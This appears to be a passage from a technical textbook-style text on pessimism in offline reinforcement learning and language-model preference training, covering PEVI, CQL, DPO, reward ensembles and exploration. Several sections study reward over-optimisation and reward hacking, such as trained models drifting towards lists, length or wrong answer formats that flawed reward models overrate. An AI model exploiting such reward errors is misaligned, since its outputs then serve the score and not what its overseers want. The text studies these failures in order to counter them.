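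An agent that can practise corrects this kind of error by trying the overrated action and getting a lower reward than it predicted. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such agents often inflate uncertain values on purpose, so that they collect the missing data. An offline agent can't collect more data, so if it inflates uncertain values, it will choose actions with little evidence behind them and fail when people use it.

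### Three forms of pessimism

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from an action's estimated value, with a larger penalty for actions that are rarer in the data. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), by Jin, Yang and Wang, subtracts β/√n, where n is the number of records of the action and β sets the degree of caution. The error in an average shrinks at the same rate, so four times as many records halve both the error and the penalty. An action with no records gets the lowest possible value.

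Suppose a hospital scores the benefit of a treatment from 0 to 10, and β is 5.

| Drug | Patients | Average benefit | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 6.0 | 0.25 | 5.75 |
| B | 4 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 0 | unknown | n/a | 0 |

The program recommends drug A. If 25 patients had taken drug B with the same average, B would score 7 and the program would recommend it instead. The choice also depends on β. If β is below about 4.4, the program recommends B even with four patients. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) uses medicine as an example of where such caution is needed, because an optimistic program might recommend treatments that only seem effective in limited data.

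Drug C gets 0 even if it is the best of the three, so PEVI avoids it. In return, pessimism makes it possible to guarantee that a program will do about as well as any single policy that the data cover well, whatever else is missing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that without pessimism, the standard guarantees require data that cover every policy the program might consider.

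Counting doesn't work for a robot that never visits exactly the same state twice. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, instead lowers the value estimates of actions that the new policy takes more often than the data do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still lists it among the major offline algorithms. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, express the penalty in each state as

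α × Σ π(a) × (π(a)/π_data(a) − 1)

where π(a) is the new policy's probability of taking action a, π_data(a) is that action's share of the data, and α sets the strength. Suppose the recorded drivers braked 90% of the time in some situation and swerved 10% of the time. A policy with the same proportions has no penalty. One that always brakes has a penalty of 0.11α, and one that always swerves has a penalty of 9α. For an action that no driver took, the formula divides by zero, so the penalty has no limit.

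A third method, MOReL, first uses the data to build a model of how the world works. Many models may fit the data about equally well, and if their predictions for a state and action differ too much, MOReL treats that pair as unknown. In its plans, any unknown action leads to a halt state with the lowest possible value. MOReL assigns this value deliberately, whereas the imitation methods that gave zero reward after the end of an episode did so by accident.

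### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can keep an agent so close to its data that the rewards hardly matter. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They set every reward to zero, replaced each one with a random number between 0 and 1, or reversed its sign.

One task was hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward gives 1 point for each step the robot stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The table shows results for an algorithm called ATAC, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The recordings came from policies of different quality, and "medium-replay" contains everything a robot did while learning to reach a medium level.

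| Recordings | Recorded policy | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium-expert | 64.8 | 104.2 | 98.9 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |

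On the medium recordings, policies trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward. They also beat the 53.3 scored by a policy trained only to copy the recordings. Robots trained on zero rewards stayed up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, while the robots in the recordings fell after 457 steps on average.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. A robot that stood still for a whole episode would score about 31, because it gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays up. On the random recordings, the robot trained on negated rewards stayed up for 959 steps and scored 30.5, so it had probably learned little more than how to stay up.

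Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the steps in which the robot fell. The fourth column shows scores for the true reward with the same steps removed, which is a fairer comparison. On the random recordings, removing these steps alone raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, most of the way to the 22.6 for zero rewards. The researchers also chose each agent's settings by testing up to four combinations against the true reward. An engineer without the true reward couldn't do that, so the results probably overstate how well an agent would do in that situation.

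The study covered five algorithms and 30 datasets, 15 of walking, running and hopping robots from the D4RL collection and 15 of robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. ATAC and a similar algorithm, PSPI, were the most robust to wrong rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) did worse. On medium recordings of a two-legged walker, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were removed, so their removal seems to explain most of the failure. The rewards barely affected the decision transformer, which learns to predict actions from past data and has no explicit pessimism. Its four scores on the medium hopper recordings were all between 62 and 64.

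For the robot arms, ATAC inserted a peg 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for copying. On another insertion task, zero rewards cut its success rate from 80% to 36%. The rewards also mattered for HalfCheetah, the running task in which every episode has the same length. On a mixture of medium and expert recordings, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 46.4 with zero rewards, which was below the recordings' average of 64.4.

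If an agent does well on a dataset when trained with zero rewards, its success there with a learned reward is no evidence that the learned reward is right. Li and colleagues recommended testing offline algorithms on wrong rewards too. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same three wrong rewards to identify datasets unsuitable for testing preference learning. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that offline algorithms largely ignore rewards when all the data come from experts. It also trained a policy on zero rewards for every task. On most tasks this gave the lowest score and the true reward gave the highest, so the true reward usually still helps, even if it makes little difference on some popular datasets.

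### Pessimism as a constraint

Li and colleagues explain their results with a theorem. The labels don't constrain rewards outside the data, so they are consistent with many reward functions, including some that are extremely low everywhere else. Li and colleagues call an algorithm pessimistic enough if, under every one of these functions, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. Under the lowest of them, a policy that often left the data would do terribly. Such an algorithm must therefore behave as if its task were to earn as much labelled reward as possible without leaving the data.

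Suppose a task has 20 steps and the labels lie between −1 and 1. Any policy that stays within the data earns between −20 and 20. If the penalty for leaving the data is more than 40, even the worst policy that stays beats any policy certain to leave. Ruling out a policy with only a 1% chance of leaving takes a penalty of more than 4,000, so a stricter constraint requires much more pessimism.

If every policy that stays within the data is good, wrong reward labels can't do much harm, since they only affect which of these good policies the agent learns. Li and colleagues call this property of the data *positive data bias*. They prove that, with enough such data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will come close to the best policy under the true reward, whichever wrong reward it trained on, provided the data contain everything the best policy would do. The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and MOReL,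 among others, but they didn't test MOReL or any other method that plans with a learned model.

Expert data have this bias because the only way to stay within them is to do what the expert did. The medium hopper recordings have it because an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are the good ones, and an agent that avoids running out of data also avoids falling. In the medium-replay recordings, the robot behaves in many different ways, some of which keep it upright without moving it forward very fast, so the agent needs accurate rewards to choose between them. Collecting more varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards, although it also raises the best score the agent could reach with the right ones.

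### The key and the lava

Positive data bias doesn't require most of the recorded behaviour to be good. Li and colleagues show this with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other move, and an agent that reaches the key can stay there without further penalty. In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops there.

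A program that copied the most common action in each state walked into the lava and scored −1.19. PEVI scored 0.92, the highest possible score, whether it was given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

The reason is easiest to see with zero rewards. PEVI gives any state with no recorded continuation a value below the lowest return the task allows. That value is −1 without the count penalty, which is unnecessary here because the result of every move is certain. The 100 good episodes last the full 20 steps and end with a value of 0. Working backwards from these values, PEVI values the route to the key at 0 and the route into the lava at −1. Copying fails because it depends only on how common each action is in the current state, not on whether the data will run out later.

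The result depends on the decision to stop recording at the lava. If the 400 bad episodes had also continued for 20 steps, both routes would have stayed within the data, and the zero rewards would not have led PEVI to choose the key. A count penalty would even have favoured the lava, because its route has four times as many records. The lengths of the recordings, rather than the rewards, contained information about the lava because somebody had treated touching it as a failure.

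The robot-arm tasks worked similarly. Li and colleagues changed them so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded, and marked that ending as a state the agent could stay in for ever. Failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. Without the markers, successful attempts would also have lasted 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say the data would not generally have been positively biased.

### When the data are badly biased

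The same mechanism can preserve bad behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward won't produce the right policy if staying within the data conflicts with what people want. They give racial and gender bias as examples, and point out that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove such bias.

Suppose drug B is better than drug A for everyone, but doctors have given B to 400 men and only 4 women, while 400 men and 400 women have taken A. With the averages and penalty from the earlier table, B scores 7.75 for men and 5.5 for women, and A scores 5.75 for both. The program therefore recommends B to men and A to women. Every recorded benefit is correct, and the recommendations differ only because doctors rarely gave B to women. More records of women taking B would solve the problem, but an offline program can't collect them.

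Engineers can also use the mechanism deliberately, by deleting records of behaviour they don't want. Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning "intrinsically safe" if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy stays within them. They tested this on 16 simulated tasks by removing every step with a recorded safety cost and running ordinary algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, kept its total cost within the limit on nine tasks. The best of several specialised safety algorithms, chosen separately for each task, did so on seven. But on four tasks that involved driving or moving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Li and colleagues suspect that a safe policy is hard to learn from those datasets, since the specialised algorithms struggled too.

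One advantage of deleting records rather than penalising them is that nobody has to collect examples of harm. A hospital can train a program on acceptable treatments without first recording what happens when doctors give dangerous ones.

### Zero labels for recorded actions

When only the rewards are missing, the recordings still show where each action leads. A laboratory might have a few recordings of a robot cutting an onion, with rewards supplied by a person, and thousands of other kitchen recordings with no rewards for that task. Yu and colleagues found that giving every unrewarded step a reward of zero and training a pessimistic algorithm on all the recordings often works surprisingly well.

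The method gives unscored steps the lowest reward the task allows. Rewards in the analysis run from 0 to 1, so that label is zero. If the scale ran from −1 to 1, a label of zero would count an unscored step as average, so the method would use −1 instead.

The program may still choose an unscored action that is given the lowest reward, because an action's value also includes later rewards. Suppose the lowest reward is 0, opening a door earns 1 point, the discount factor is 0.99, and an unlabelled recording shows the robot walking up to the door. That step is worth 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the program can use the recording to reach the reward. An action that appears in no recording would be valued as if it and every later step earned the lowest reward.

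Wrong labels do little harm when they affect all actions equally. Suppose action A is worth 0.8 and action B 0.5, and a person has scored 10% of the records of each. If the unscored records are labeled zero, the averages are 0.08 and 0.05, so A still ranks first. If the person has instead scored 50% of the records for B, its average rises to 0.25 and B ranks above A.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on hopper, using 10,000 labelled steps and about a million unlabelled ones.

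| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Labelled steps only | Zero labels | Zero labels, selected steps | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
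| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Labels of zero helped in five of the seven cases. The gains were largest when the unlabelled recordings were better than the labelled ones, even though zero is most wrong there. Li and colleagues' theorem suggests that this is because an agent that stays close to expert recordings will do well almost regardless of the labels.

The two failures have different causes. Combining expert and medium steps lowered the score from 77.1 to 64.8, although Yu and colleagues describe this combination as a success. The zero labels didn't cause the drop, because true rewards gave 64.6. With medium and random steps, true rewards raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, while zero labels lowered it to 9.9. The random steps added little good behaviour, and the zero labels distorted their comparison with the medium steps.

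The fifth column shows the results of adding an unlabelled step only if its pessimistic value is high compared with the values of the labelled steps. This selection turned both failures into small gains. On ten robot-arm tasks learned from camera images, the average success rate was 61% with labelled data only, 67% with zero labels and 75% with this selection.

In a maze task with a four-legged robot, giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero scored 82.7, while scoring those steps with a reward learned from the labelled ones scored 0. Yu and colleagues argue that a learned reward is too high in some places and that training pushes the policy towards those places, as in over-optimisation. Rewards on this scale run from 0 to 1, so a label of zero can be too low but not too high.

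Their proofs assume that every state and action appears somewhere in the combined data, so they cover missing rewards but not untried actions. The proofs also suggest that zero labels are most useful in long tasks. The error from having too little data grows with the square of the task's length, while the error from wrong labels grows only linearly.

### Fewer zeros and better-chosen labels

Researchers still fill in missing rewards with zeros. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies which rewards are most useful to collect when people can score only a few states, and it assigns the remaining states zero or the minimum reward before training.

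More recent work replaces the fixed zero with a cautious estimate. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, keep the rewards that people supply and fit a reward model to them. Following an earlier method called Provable Data Sharing, they then give each unscored step a reward of

max(estimate − uncertainty margin, 0)

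If the model estimates a reward of 0.7 with a margin of 0.2, the step gets 0.5. If the margin is 0.9, it gets 0. With no labels, every step gets 0, as in Yu and colleagues' method. With high probability, the cautious estimate never exceeds the true reward, so it avoids overestimation, the main weakness of ordinary learned rewards. It approaches the true reward as people add labels. The guarantee holds if rewards are never negative and are a weighted sum of known features.

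Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is the sum of two terms, which correspond closely to the two kinds of silence. The first depends on which states and actions the recordings contain. The second depends on how uncertain the rewards are in the places the best policy would visit, and only this term shrinks as people label more steps.

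Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy would visit, so the program uses its current policy as a guide. It requests labels for steps that both have uncertain rewards and lead towards states that currently look valuable. In tests on a variety of tasks, this method needed only a small number of labels to perform nearly as well as training with every reward known. But if the recordings omit an action that the best policy needs, labelling every recorded step would not supply it.

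## Penalties on unfamiliar responses in language-model training

A language model in training can write as many new responses as computing time allows, whereas an offline program can't try a new drug. The reward model scores each response, even if raters never compared anything like it. Training against these scores leads to over-optimisation, so engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to familiar responses. The definition of "familiar" varies by method.

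### The reference-model penalty

The standard penalty compares the model in training with the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before preference training began. For each prompt, training maximises the average, over the model's own responses y, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score, π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure how far a policy had moved. The best policy under this objective is

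π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others, which all have the same score. The trained model writes the bad response 1.2% of the time with β = 2, 13% with β = 1, and 96% with β = 0.5. The penalty therefore discourages unusual responses, but a high enough score can outweigh it. The penalty completely rules out only responses that the reference model never writes.

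The penalty formula does not use the raters' comparisons. Suppose the reference model writes response F 20% of the time and response G only 0.1% of the time. Raters have compared G with other responses a hundred times but have never seen anything like F. Raising F to 40% adds a penalty of 0.7β each time the model writes it, while raising G to 10% adds 4.6β, even though there is more evidence about G.

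This mismatch is common because the compared responses often come from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4. Engineers use the dataset to train much smaller models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that people want the model to move away from the reference model wherever they can be confident that the change is an improvement.

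### Disagreement between reward models

A more direct approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is. Engineers can do this with an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Training makes the models tend to agree about responses similar to those compared, but they extrapolate differently to unfamiliar ones. A wide spread of scores therefore suggests that the comparisons provide little evidence about a response.

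Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time.

Engineers can combine the ensemble members' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The minimum works only if the members share a zero point, as Hadfield-Menell found with worst-case planning. Eisenstein and colleagues met this requirement by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

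Other reward models output a whole distribution of possible scores. Hahami and colleagues derive a single pessimistic score from such a distribution:

pessimistic score = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals μ − σ²/(2β). The paper uses the same β as in the reference-model penalty but notes that the two could differ.

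Suppose a familiar response has an estimated value of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | unfamiliar |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.9 | 1.5 | familiar |
| Lowest of five members, on average | 1.88 | 1.34 | familiar |
| Pessimistic formula, β = 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.5 | familiar |

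If both estimates are unbiased, the unfamiliar response is better 69% of the time, and choosing the familiar one loses half a point on average. The case for pessimism is that a system searching for high scores tends to pick overestimates, as an offline program does with untried actions.

The bell-curve formula can penalize a response too heavily when ensemble members split into groups with very different scores. Suppose eight members score a response at 3 and two score it at −1. With β = 0.25, the bell-curve formula, the mean minus a variance term, gives −3.5, far below any member's score, whereas the exact formula gives −0.6. Hahami and colleagues also warn that with five members, the estimated variance is typically wrong by about 71%.

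Some methods train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues cite work that fine-tunes it to give cautious scores, so policy training can still use a single score. They also cite a method that learns a range of possible rewards and trains the policy on the lower part of that range.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, much of the benefit of using several reward models came from averaging their scores, without explicit pessimism. Averaging already lowers a high score that only one model gives. When a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time on average. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining raised this to 90%. More cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models, but the mean was usually at or near the top, and using the minimum score generally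 did worse than the alternatives.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't help if all its members make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8% of the responses in their data for a helpful assistant were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the assistant wrote lists roughly half the time. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. In each case, the ensemble's members all scored the changed responses higher.

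*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure in training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came from an ensemble of models that evaluated each solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how shared errors make uncertainty look too small. Suppose there are J members, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

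- variance of the ensemble's average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
- expected variance between members' scores = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five ensemble members, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the scores typically differ from their average by 0.4, but that average is typically wrong by 0.92. The unfamiliar response has an average score of 2.5. Subtracting the standard deviation of 0.4 gives 2.1, which is higher than the familiar response's 1.9. Subtracting the typical error of 0.92 instead gives about 1.6, which is lower. Increasing the ensemble to 100 members would reduce the typical error only to 0.90.

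An ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if people valued long answers one point more and the members were right. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, but a single outside judge is not enough, because that judge's own mistakes look like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that using two judges with independent errors removes this distortion, and suggest combining, for example, an exact answer checker with a separate language model.

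### Predicting the reward model's features

Another approach measures unfamiliarity without relying on disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a method that researchers had used to make game-playing programs explore. A small network learns to predict a fixed network's output on familiar inputs, and it tends to predict badly on unfamiliar ones. The game-playing programs got extra reward for finding unfamiliar inputs, and Yu and colleagues turned that reward into a penalty.

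Their fixed network is the first part of the reward model, which turns a prompt and response into a list of internal features. The small network learns to predict those features on responses that the language model wrote to GSM8K's training problems. Its squared error then lowers the score of each new response:

cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

The language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 responses per problem, and the program selected the one with the highest score. A response counted as good only if its final answer was correct. The main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Besides GSM8K, the tests included harder mathematics problems from MATH-500 and varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard, and the small network was not retrained for them. The table gives accuracy at the best number of responses and at 512.

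| Task | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty reduced over-optimisation on all three tasks. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the required answer format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first.

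Accuracy depended on what the small network predicted. The best accuracy at 512 responses was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's features and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network. Larger predictors fitted the familiar responses more closely, but the answers selected with them were slightly worse, probably because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar responses.

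On the two harder tasks, the program did best when it ignored the reward score and chose the response with the smallest prediction error. That method relies only on how closely responses resemble what the language model usually writes, without any judgement of the individual responses. It suits problems with a single correct answer and a fixed format, where an unusual response is often wrong. Yu and colleagues expect similar results for safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only reasoning.

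The small network is also not trained on the raters' comparisons. Yu and colleagues use the language model's own responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, and say that prompts from that data would be ideal. So this penalty has the same gap as the reference-model penalty. A response that the language model often writes may count as familiar even if nobody has judged one like it.

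### Direct preference optimisation outside the comparisons

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under the reference-model penalty, and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the language model's probabilities. If raters prefer A to B, training increases

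log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))

Suppose raters compared response A with response B, and nobody compared a third response, C, with anything. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so it puts no direct limit on the probability of C.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| First possible result | 98% | 0.98% | 1.02% |
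| Second possible result | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |

Both models make A 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same loss, but the second model nearly always gives a response that nobody judged.

With a separate reward model and an explicit penalty, C's probability depends on its score. If the reward model put C halfway between A and B, and A again became 100 times as likely as B, the best policy would write C about 2% of the time. The reward model could still overrate C, but the penalty would count against C each time the policy wrote it during training.

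*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which the reference model never writes C but a policy that writes it 90% of the time still minimises the loss. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that DPO training would leave C's probability at zero if it started there. This objection doesn't apply to the table above, where C starts at 10%. The same paper argues that the advantage of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used with a reward model, comes from the explicit penalty and not from a better loss.

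In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncompared responses, but the explicit penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error.

Similar shifts occur in language models. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell gradually during training. Probabilities must add up to one, so other responses became more likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) calls this "probability displacement" and describes a tendency for the probabilities of both compared responses to approach zero. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's can keep improving as long as the rejected one's falls faster.

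The probability that shifts to other responses doesn't reliably go to better ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if an excellent response is missing from the comparisons, DPO has no mechanism for making it more likely. Its probability may still rise by accident, along with the probability of bad responses.

### A pessimistic version of DPO

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style model on each. It then applies a correction that puts the models on a common scale for each prompt, and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any model assigns it.

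Leaving aside the correction, suppose three models give response A probabilities of 30%, 28% and 32%, and response C probabilities of 60%, 5% and 2%. A averages 30% and C averages 22%, but their minimums are 28% and 2%. PEPO uses the minimums, so it writes A 14 times as often as C. To do so, it can draw responses from the first model and accept A 93% of the time (28/30) but C only 3% of the time (2/60), drawing again after each rejection.

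Barla and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PEPO comes close to any policy that the comparisons cover well, provided there are enough of them. The measure of coverage, averaged over prompts, is

C* = Σ π*(y)² / π_data(y)

where π* is the policy we want to match and π_data(y) is the share of response y in the data. If π* always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10. If that response makes up only 1%, C* is 100, and the bound requires about ten times as many comparisons. Ordinary DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy, as guarantees without pessimism do in offline reinforcement learning.

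PEPO's guarantee holds even when the model that wrote the compared responses is unknown, whereas earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required at least approximate knowledge of that model. But if the best policy relies on a response that is absent from the data, C* is infinite and the guarantee doesn't ensure that PEPO matches that policy. The proof also covers only a finite list of prompts and responses with no generalisation between them. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for ordinary text. Extending the result to models that generalise, without knowing where the data came from, is an open problem.

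In practice, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the models' probabilities one token at a time. They trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the original model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped significantly, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble was large enough. At its best epoch, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two earlier pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding models to the ensemble eventually made some results worse, because each model had fewer comparisons to learn from.

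### Good responses that pessimism rejects

Pessimism can also discard useful new responses. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several methods on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. A separate reward model, which they didn't use in training, measured improvement over the initial policy. These are the highest average improvements at any point in training:

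| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 |
| Mean minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Worst plausible reward | 0.79 |
| Worst plausible regret | 1.43 |

The two ensemble rules and the worst-case method all peaked lower than plain PPO. However, comparing peaks favours methods that improve quickly and then decline, since engineers only get the peak result if they know when to stop training. None of the methods used an explicit reference-model penalty, so the results don't show how much pessimism would help when combined with one.

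The worst-case method loses useful information in the reward model's ranking. Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and the total error in the scores could be up to 2 points. In the worst case, all of the error falls on the response the policy gives most often, so the method divides the probability equally between the top two. Favouring the higher-scoring one would raise the expected score by less than it would raise the possible loss from error.

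Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst *regret*, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same possible reward function. In this example, their method gives the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. It counts a missed opportunity as a loss, as does comparing the lava robot's route with all its other routes. In training, it adds a bonus to responses that score well but still have a low probability, so it sometimes encourages responses that a pessimistic penalty would suppress.

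### Seeking out unfamiliar responses

If raters are still available, a system can resolve its uncertainty by asking them. Under an optimistic default, it assumes an uncertain response might be very good and seeks it out for people to judge. Hahami and colleagues' formula has an optimistic counterpart, which is μ + σ²/2β for a bell curve. With β = 0.5, the familiar response scores 2.01 and the unfamiliar one 3.5, so the system shows raters the unfamiliar one.

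The gain comes from choosing after the judgement. If raters could reveal both true values, choosing the better response would give 2.7 points on average, compared with 2.5 for always choosing the unfamiliar response and 2.0 for always choosing the familiar one. A bad response uses one judgement, and that judgement can also improve the scores of similar responses.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) found that choosing queries by uncertainty achieved high performance with far fewer queries. Its best method was based on *Thompson sampling*, in which the system randomly draws a plausible reward function and picks the response that scores highest under it. In the example, the unfamiliar response would score highest in 69% of draws.

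Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied the idea to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their system updates the language model and the reward model after each batch of comparisons, and uses an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare next. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. The comparisons came from a larger reward model, so the reduction may differ with human raters. The continual updating also contributed to the gain, since the standard method compared only responses from the initial model.

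The reference-model penalty can interfere with optimistic exploration. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common approach as adding an exploration bonus to the training objective. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that one popular bonus has no effect on the resulting policies under the standard penalty. With several other measures of distance from the reference model, this bonus favours responses the reference model already writes often. The bonus rewards scores that remain high after the penalty is subtracted, so the penalty pulls the search back towards familiar responses. Their version corrects this by giving a larger bonus to responses the reference model seldom writes, and it generally improved on training without a bonus.

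Optimism makes sense while raters can judge a response before anyone relies on it and their judgments can still change the model. Pessimism makes more sense when the response goes straight to a user, especially if a mistake would do serious harm or the system has searched thousands of candidates for the highest score. A developer can use both by showing raters the most informative responses during training and giving users the responses that score highest under pessimism.

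This division of labour also requires responses to be safe to judge. A rater can read a bad chatbot answer and reject it without harm, but if the response is a command that deletes files, somebody has to judge it before the computer runs it.

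## Agents that ask before acting in unfamiliar situations

Caution alone doesn't always keep an agent safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent must take one of two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent's experience gives it no way to tell which is which. Treating both actions as neutral, or both as off-limits, doesn't help it choose. It can do better than chance only by asking someone who knows.

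In research on this approach, the agent asks a *mentor*, who may be a person or a trusted program. The agent needs a rule for when to ask, and how well this works depends largely on whether the mentor has a good answer.

### A pessimist with a mentor

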